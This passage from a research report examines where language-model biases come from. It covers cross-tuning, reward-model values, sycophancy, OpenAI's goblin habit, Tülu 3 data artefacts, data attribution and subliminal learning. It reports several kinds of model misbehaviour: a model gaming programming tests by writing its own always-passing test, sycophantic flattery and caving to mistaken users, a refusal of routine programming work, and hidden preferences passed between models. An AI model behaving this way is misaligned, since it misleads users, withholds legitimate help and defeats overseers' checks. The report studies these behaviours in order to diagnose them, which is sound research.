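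The fine-tuning was also lighter than a developer would use. To save money, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85 percent of the exam improvement from full fine-tuning, but they didn't reproduce the biases nearly as well. For belief bias on valid arguments, the lightly tuned T5 averaged 0.10, compared with 0.50 for Google's version, which was fully tuned on the same kind of data. For status-quo bias, the scores were 0.19 and 0.86. Across all the biases, the correlation between the lighter models and the originals was 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. With heavier fine-tuning, the instruction data might therefore have explained more of the variation.

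The volunteers' versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, three of each, offer a partial check because they were fully fine-tuned, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. They again clustered more by base than by data, with a silhouette of 0.096 for base and 0.014 for data. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Some of the similarity within each base could also come from the training recipe, because one team trained all three Mistral models and two other teams trained the Llama models.

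Even a solid effect of the base model could come from something other than the pretraining text. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion, and a different architecture, with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so the replication is more useful on this point than its size suggests.

### Cross-tuning with preference training

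All of these models are old, and the experiment included no reinforcement learning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which uses the same 30-bias benchmark, describes earlier research in which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models did. They showed no comparable improvement on other biases. In the cross-tuning experiment, framing depended on the base model more than any other bias did, so reasoning training may be able to change even a bias that depends heavily on the base model.

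In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a factorial experiment with preference training. They trained all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two sets of preference data and two training methods (direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with a reward model). In their politeness test, a friend has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model chooses what to say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind and to how it comes across.

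Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, with both datasets and both methods. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than training on a dataset that emphasises harmlessness, but the difference between the models remained. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

The one exception was the researchers' estimate of the balance between information and kindness that a model seems to aim to project. On a scale where 1 means purely informative, reinforcement learning brought this balance to about 0.7 in all four combinations. With direct preference optimization, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, which could explain the convergence, though Murthy and colleagues didn't test this. Both developers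 had already instruction-tuned their starting models, which may partly explain the lasting differences between Qwen and Llama.

### What reward models inherit

Christian and colleagues looked for the same kind of persistence in reward models. They studied ten, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Using a method called exhaustive token search, they asked a question, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and scored every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all possible one-token answers and avoids the randomness of sampling.

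To summarise the rankings, they used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Across 27 phrasings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the differences reversed. This is good evidence that the models respond to what the words mean, since a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of meaning would have done so for both questions.

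The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For the models built on Gemma, the ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so communion words still outnumbered agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words, both before any post-training and after instruction tuning. To find out how large the contrast was compared with other differences between the models, they used a method from the mathematics of reinforcement learning that let them compare every word at once.

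Developers usually reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. The best possible result of such training has a known form. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer, then the trained model's probability is

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

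where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Nothing in the formula requires that one model really was trained from the other. For any two models, the implicit reward is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

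$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

When Gemma is model 1 and Llama is model 2, the answers with the highest implicit reward are those with the highest probability under Llama relative to their probability under Gemma.

The raw log-ratio can be largest for tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 3 percent of the time and Llama 30 percent, the log-ratio is ln(10) = 2.3. But if Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of $10^{-14}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 11.5. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so "Freedom" scores 0.165 × 2.3 = 0.38 and the meaningless token scores almost zero.

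To check the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the weighted score ranked all ten highest. When they applied it to the original Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. For this question, the contrast between agency and communion is among the largest differences between the two families.

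### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. They used 77,000 pairs from one source and between 13,000 and 106,000 from another.

With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model came to score words like "choice" higher, and the Llama-based one words like "families", so each moved towards the other. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took around 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap.

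The gap was more persistent with Qwen. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its distance from the Llama-based model did not shrink during training. A gap remained even with 106,000 pairs. Another group's earlier reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. The amount of data needed to close the gap therefore seems to depend on the base model and the training method, and 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold.

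The experiments share some limits with the cross-tuning study. They used low-rank adaptation and started from instruction-tuned models, although the contrast between Llama and Gemma was already present before instruction tuning. The researchers also didn't repeat runs with different seeds to measure the noise. Finally, the results are rankings of single words, and nobody has shown that a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" would treat any job applicant differently.

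Pretraining makes the families differ here, and the shared post-training data makes them more alike. Two developers who bought the same preference data could still get different reward models.

### Reconciling the results with the geopolitical findings

Bladon and Bent found almost the opposite, with base models close to neutral and families that differed after post-training. Part of the conflict arises because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Suppose base models A and B both score 0 on some influence, and post-training with either of two recipes raises A to 8 and B to 2. A before-and-after comparison would correctly show that the influence appeared in post-training, and cross-tuning would also correctly show that the difference between the models depends entirely on the base.

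Cross-tuning can only detect effects that differ between the two datasets. If Flan and Tulu-2 had the same effect on every model, the experiment would not show that the data caused it. Such shared effects exist. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently makes models across families and sizes behave less like people.

Qwen could be like base A. Its base may have picked up a leaning towards China that almost any instruction data would bring out. Bladon and Bent tested only the developers' own combinations of base and recipe, so they couldn't separate this from the effect of Alibaba's recipe. Fine-tuning the Qwen and Llama bases on the same public data would separate the two. If Qwen then favoured China and Llama didn't, the difference would come from the base.

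### Kind of influence

The division between pretraining and post-training doesn't match the division between habits of judgement, such as framing effects, and opinions on particular subjects, such as China. A preference for freedom over love, which is much more like an opinion, came from pretraining, and some habits of judgement seem to come from post-training.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven misleading cues on five model families. The cues included the sentence "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" and an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model. They counted how often models switched from a correct answer without the cue to the wrong answer the cue suggested. Llama 3.1 8B switched about 5,950 times after post-training and 11 times before it. In Gemma, Mistral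 and OLMo 2, the base models also switched less than 4 percent as often as the post-trained ones.

The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, whose base model switched 5,580 times, more than its post-trained version. Alibaba had used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the model's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may have contributed to the result, but they couldn't test it. If they are right, an influence that looks like a product of pretraining may come from the post-training of an earlier model.

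### Method of measurement

Huang and Cai (2026) came to a different conclusion about the same general behaviour in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the training histories of 30 models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral dilemma and a verdict it had supposedly already reached. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. In the base version of OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 54 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. In most of the 30 histories, the model already yielded to users before post-training, which then increased or decreased the tendency.

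Differences in how the teams tested the base models probably explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts as the post-trained models and counted only switches from a correct answer to a particular wrong one. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which base models can follow, and compared the probabilities of two possible verdicts. Their test could detect shifts too small to change a model's top answer, and it didn't require the model to answer correctly at first.

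The content of pretraining matters too. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of disagreement rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when the developer introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. In both models, it grew when training began to include many instructions, but only Apertus's developer calls that stage post-training.

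A better measurement might also reveal a preference that a base model has but doesn't show. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in OLMo 3 7B's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They could do this after 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding these early sycophancy directions to the activations of the fully post-trained model still made it more sycophantic.

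Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as support for the view that post-training brings out traits instead of installing them. The result shows that the means of expressing a trait exist very early, but not that the model tends to express it. A model needs some representation of sycophancy just to predict a flatterer's words in a novel, even if it doesn't tend to flatter anyone. Similarly, a "pro-China" direction in Qwen's base model would not be enough to show that the base model prefers China.

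### Strength and aim of post-training

The amount and purpose of post-training offer a more promising explanation. Neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was meant to change how models respond to framing, and ordinary preference data isn't meant to make them value freedom over love. But developers deliberately train their models on how to handle political questions, with far more training than a light fine-tune.

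*Value Drifts* (2025) tested part of this idea. Supervised fine-tuning brought models' stances close to those in the instruction data, and the stances then persisted. Preference training on widely used datasets changed them very little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Preference training could override the stances from fine-tuning when it used artificial datasets built so that the two answers differed sharply in values. So a base model's values may persist through training on 77,000 preference pairs because few of those pairs involve those values.

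Huang and Cai's most detailed results also suggest that the type of post-training matters. They recorded how strongly each model yielded to pressure on each of 240 questions and tested which earlier or related model best predicted the pattern. One of the models was Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1. After they accounted for its answers without pressure, using the version saved after preference training as a predictor removed 85 percent of the remaining error. Using a model that another team had built on the same base removed only 19 percent.

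One dilemma is about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict from 12 to 94 percent in one descendant of Llama 3.1 8B and from 49 to 60 percent in another. Two models with the same base may therefore be vulnerable on different questions.

For five versions of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning, the base model removed between 33 and 94 percent of the remaining error. It removed less than 10 percent for the versions that had been through the full sequence. All of these versions share one base, so the difference must come from post-training. It is less clear whether the amount or the type of training matters.

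This also helps explain why Huang and Cai found so little inheritance when Itzhak and colleagues had found some. The cross-tuned models had light fine-tuning and no preference training, and Itzhak and colleagues averaged their bias vectors over 200 scenarios per bias. When they compared individual scenarios, the silhouette score for grouping by base model fell to 0.066, and the score for grouping by instruction data rose to 0.034. The base model seems to shape general tendencies more than reactions to particular cases.

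### Cross-tuning for hidden influences

None of these experiments tested how an applicant's name affects hiring decisions, but the same design would work. An auditor would fine-tune two base models on each of two public datasets, using three seeds for each combination, and give every resulting model the 1,336 pairs of résumés from the earlier worked example. Each model's effect size would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. If changing the seed adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two base models would have a standard error of about 0.75 points, and the interaction contrast about 1.5. A 3-point difference between base models would be easy to detect, but a 3-point interaction would be borderline detectable.

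A third dataset, containing only mathematics and code, would also test Arcuschin and colleagues' idea that post-training overcorrects for discrimination. If models trained on that data favoured women just as much, overcorrection in post-training could not be the main explanation, and the auditor would need to look for the cause in pretraining. If the preference appeared only with the general datasets, the auditor would next need to find which of their examples produced it.

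## Tracing an influence to particular examples or rewards

Cross-tuning can show that a dataset produced a preference, but post-training datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of examples. To remove the preference without discarding the whole dataset, a developer needs to know which examples to change. If the preference came from reinforcement learning, the developer needs to know which reward to change.

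Suppose an auditor suspects that a model prefers women in hiring because it was trained on 5,000 examples in which the assistant discusses discrimination against women at work. If so, models trained on more of these examples should prefer women more strongly, which is a dose-response pattern. The preference should also shrink when the auditor retrains the model without them. Removing any 5,000 examples changes the training a little, so the auditor should compare this result with that of retraining without 5,000 random examples.

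Each comparison needs several runs. With the noise assumed in the earlier cross-tuning example (0.8 points from the résumés and 1 point from the seed), the difference would have a standard error of about 1.05 points after three runs of each kind. A 3-point drop would be clear, but a 1-point drop would need 27 runs of each kind to be equally clear.

Removing examples can also miss a real cause. If two sets of examples can each produce the preference alone, removing either one changes nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. Adding the suspected examples to a dataset that doesn't produce the preference helps catch this error.

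### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's search for why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a mostly harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

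A rise after a launch is only a correlation, since users may also have started asking about different things. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that frequency alone doesn't establish a tic and recommends a baseline of text written for similar purposes and audiences. Comparing the old and new models on the same prompts would have been fairer.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. That makes a general internet fashion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, and the personality's system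 prompt (its standing instructions) asked for playful language.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this, but the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so it isn't clear that the reward responded to the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would settle that, just as changing only the name on a résumé tests the effect of the name. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common whatever the reason for their scores, so this reward should produce more mentions of goblins either way.

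That explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but something else in training could also have caused it by affecting both conditions.

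OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's training outputs, the company reuses some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then mentions goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The loop would produce such examples, but finding them doesn't show how much they contributed to the habit. If mentions without the prompt rose within a single run of reinforcement learning, the habit could have spread before the company reused any outputs.

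Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Because this changed the instructions and not the model, it is causal evidence about the prompt but not about the reward. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

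For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both makes sense as a repair, but even if a later model never mentioned goblins, we couldn't tell which change worked. The post doesn't report the decisive experiment, which would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. There is good evidence that the reward increased goblin mentions in Nerdy responses, but weaker evidence that it also caused them everywhere else.

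### Goblins under controlled conditions

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on answers that mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt for each model, and then tested the models with that prompt and others. For three of the training prompts, models mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8 percent of answers with the training prompt and 0.4 percent with others. Training with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also kept the habit confined to that prompt. The habit spread much more when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3 4B mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers with that prompt and 39 percent with others.

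The researchers also trained models in two stages, first to mention goblins with no system prompt and then with one of the three prompts. Under prompts not used in training, the models mentioned goblins at a rate of 46.4 percent after the first stage and 68 percent after the second. So training with a special prompt did change behaviour under other prompts once the model already had the habit without a system prompt.

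If ChatGPT works the same way, Nerdy training alone might not have spread the goblins, and reusing outputs in ordinary training data could have mattered more. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model learned to cheat by supplying its own test, which always passed. It did this in about 50 percent of its answers with the training prompt and 54 percent with a prompt that forbade cheating. Nobody has run the matching experiment with goblins, so how they spread is uncertain.

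### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

An earlier case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell which change caused a behaviour when several are made together. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed how feedback, memory and newer data were used, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

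Comparing the update with the previous version shows that something in the update caused the problem, but not which change did. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models. Even then, there might not be a single cause, because the problem might appear only when two changes are combined, in which case removing either one would fix it.

### Accidental patterns in Tülu 3's data

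In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) were able to run the kind of retraining experiment missing from the goblin case, using Tülu 3, whose training data is all public. In their account, developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and models also learn accidental patterns within the chunks.

The first step was to search for odd behaviours with a tool called SURF. It writes prompts with various combinations of features, uses another model to judge the answers, and concentrates on the features that produced the worst failures. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. GPT-5.1 answered a list of plans for sunny and rainy days with computer code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5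 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Because SURF looks for failures, these examples don't indicate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

A second tool, TURF, traces a failure to patterns in the training data:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.
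2. For the failed answer, one model describes the response without knowing what was wrong with it. Another model picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
3. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts which groups their prompts belong to.
4. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failed prompt belongs to the group with the highest count.

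Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used elaborate language. TURF linked the code to formal vocabulary, which appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 percent of the time in a single coding dataset. But TURF uses raw counts, so a feature that is common throughout the data can score highly without any special connection to the behaviour. Its results are candidate causes that still need testing.

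When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, to ordinary maths questions, Tülu 3 used a Python algebra package 50 percent more often. It couldn't run the package, so it invented the output, and its accuracy fell. The experiment shows that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, but not where the model learned the link. The likely source is a maths dataset in which 23 percent of prompts contain LaTeX and 65 percent of responses use the package. In the other maths datasets, only 0.07 percent of prompts contain LaTeX. Confirming the source would require changing the data and retraining the model.

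The researchers traced Tülu 3's habit of ending solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct" to its training data, where more than 100,000 examples follow this pattern. When they deleted the phrase from the data, the retrained models never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. Adding examples with the phrase made it more frequent, and adding similar examples without it made it less frequent.

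Another retraining experiment concerned a more harmful habit, rejecting true premises. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and give responses that correct them. The model learned to reject true premises as well, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples reduced the false denials, as did adding questions with true premises. The retrained models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises.

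The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the larger set also reduced the denials. Examples that don't mention inventors apparently made the model more likely to contradict people in general. An auditor who looked only for training examples resembling the failure would have missed these.

These findings all concern supervised fine-tuning, and the retraining experiments didn't include the full later stages of training. Across Tülu 3's released versions, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the accidental patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

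Another limitation of TURF is that it starts from a visibly wrong answer. A hidden influence shows up only across many pairs, so TURF would have no single answer to start from.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Gradient-based data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, and it can start from a comparison between pairs. It avoids retraining the model once per example, which for Tülu 3 would mean about 940,000 times.

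The method requires expressing the behaviour as a number, $f(\theta)$, that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. For a hidden influence, this could be the log-odds of accepting the female version of a résumé minus the log-odds of accepting the male version. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on training example $z$, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how much the loss changes with each parameter. The behaviour then changes by approximately

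$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The product is positive if the training step moves the parameters in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. The TracIn method adds up these products over several checkpoints. Influence functions instead estimate how the finished model would change if an example had counted slightly more or less in training.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the behaviour depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0). Training example A moves the parameters by (0.5, 0) and example B moves them by (0.6, 8). Their dot products with the gradient are 0.5 and 0.6, so B ranks first, although nearly all of its update is unrelated to the behaviour. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the update and ranks A first, with 1 for A and 0.07 for B. Ranking by size alone would also put B first, even though it uses no information about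 the behaviour. A method that appears to find the cause may therefore only be finding large updates.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested how well these methods work in reinforcement learning. BehaviorTrace, the testing software released with the paper, plants a behaviour whose cause is known. Nautiyal first gave the model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. A good attribution method should pick out the answers that received the bonus.

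Retraining showed that such answers can be a real cause. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal retrained three models without the answers that had received the bonus. Out of 20 test prompts, the number that produced QZXBT fell by seven, three and six. Removing the same number of random other answers had no effect in any of the three models. But one model still produced QZXBT on about 65 percent of the prompts after the removal because the ten initial examples had already taught it the link, so the bonus explains only the increase above that level.

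The gradient methods did much worse. In the main setup, between 38 and 42 percent of the answers that the cosine method ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no reference to QZXBT, gave nearly the same result and did better in two of the three runs.

The training algorithm explains why. For each prompt, it generates four answers and weights each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers score 0, none of them changes the model. If one gets a bonus of 8 and the others score 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the weights are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The bonus therefore created updates that would not otherwise have happened, and the methods were mostly detecting which steps had updates. Among those early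 steps, all the methods did about as well as chance, partly because they assigned every answer in a step the same gradient.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each answer in a newly generated set. By this point, 82 to 93 percent of the model's answers contained QZXBT, so answers without it were unusual. The probability the model assigned to each answer identified the QZXBT answers at least as well as any gradient method. After adjusting for that probability, the gradient's direction ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it 49, 62 and 63 percent of the time in the three runs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, the 62 percent figure fell to 53 percent.

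However, gradients for the QZXBT tokens alone, taken where they occurred in real answers, did point in a consistent direction in all three runs. Attribution might therefore work better on short passages than on whole answers, but a made-up word is an unusually easy target. The experiments also used a single small model and one training algorithm. Still, these methods struggled with a planted cause confined to a short period, which suggests they would also struggle to find the source of a 3-point preference in hiring.

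Researchers can check whether an attribution is useful by retraining the model. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changed the relationship between Llama 3.2 3B's internal features and its refusals. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all 200.

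Other attributions don't pass this kind of check. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that made four models give harmful answers when strengthened. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make the models harmful, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did, so the format or wording seems to have mattered as well as the subject matter.

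### When no small set of examples is responsible

Sometimes an influence can't be traced to a small group of examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a mistaken user.

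In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The prompts and answers were the same both times, so the change in which answers were preferred must have caused the drop.

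Searching for individual pairs responsible for the sycophancy would have missed this. Blank and colleagues used an attribution method to flag pairs that seemed to encourage sycophancy, but removing 60,000 of them didn't reduce it. Part of the explanation is that sycophancy rose with the number of randomly chosen pairs and reached its full level at about 75,000, so removing 60,000 left more than enough to produce the full effect. A developer might similarly find that no particular examples cause a hiring preference, even though the dataset as a whole does.

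### What an outsider can establish

Outsiders can measure an influence with paired inputs, and repeating the test on successive releases can show roughly when it appeared. But a release usually combines many changes, as the GPT-4o update did, so the date doesn't show which change caused the influence.

Even the trigger can be hard to describe. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They saw no clear pattern in which wordings made it say no. They couldn't search the training data for one, as they could have with Tülu 3, because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's.

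Outsiders can train an open model on the kind of data they suspect, as Zhao and colleagues did with goblins. If the behaviour appears, similar data may have caused it in the commercial model, but so could something else. Showing which cause was responsible requires the developer's data and rewards, and usually its computing power. Users noticed ChatGPT's goblins, but they had no way to discover that a reward favoured goblins, and they can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

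Outsiders can go much further with models like Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues suggested that disabled applicants fare worse with Olmo 3 partly because its safety data contains few conversations advocating equality for disabled people. Anyone with enough computing power could test this by retraining the model from the same base with increasing numbers of such conversations and measuring the penalty for disability each time. As a control, they could add equal numbers of unrelated conversations instead. If only the conversations about disability reduced the penalty, and more of them reduced it further, that would be good evidence that their scarcity was part of the cause.

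## Checking whether one model passed the influence to another

Two model families can share an influence that neither learned from web text if one developer trained its model on outputs from the other's. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* notes that the answers in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek-R1. If Olmo 3 and QwQ-32B favoured the same applicants, an auditor shouldn't count them as two independent cases.

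Developers may not disclose this kind of training. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a memo from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, treats foreign labs' distillation of American frontier models as theft of intellectual property. Foreign labs that distill these models therefore have a good reason not to disclose it.

An auditor who has the training data could still miss the connection, because a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data that never mentions it.

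### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and the journal *Nature* published their work the following year. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. They gave the model a system prompt saying that it loves cats. This version is the teacher.
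2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, a teacher might write 654, 823 and 571.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal in one word.

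After training on 25,800 of these lists, one student said "cat" 87 percent of the time. The researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a set of adjustments called an adapter, and they used a very small adapter. When they adjusted all the parameters instead, the student said "cat" only 3 percent of the time.

Asking a student model directly can also miss the preference. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both direct answers and mentions in everyday replies.

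### The argument from shared initialization

Cloud and colleagues found that the number experiment mostly worked only when the teacher and student had the same base model. They also gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point would help, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version follows.

Let both models start with the parameters $\theta_0$, and let $p(\theta)$ measure a model's preference for owls. One small training step strengthens the teacher's preference, changing its parameters by $\Delta = \alpha\nabla p(\theta_0)$. The step also slightly changes the teacher's output on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters, the output changes by about $J\Delta$.

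The student then takes a small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters change by

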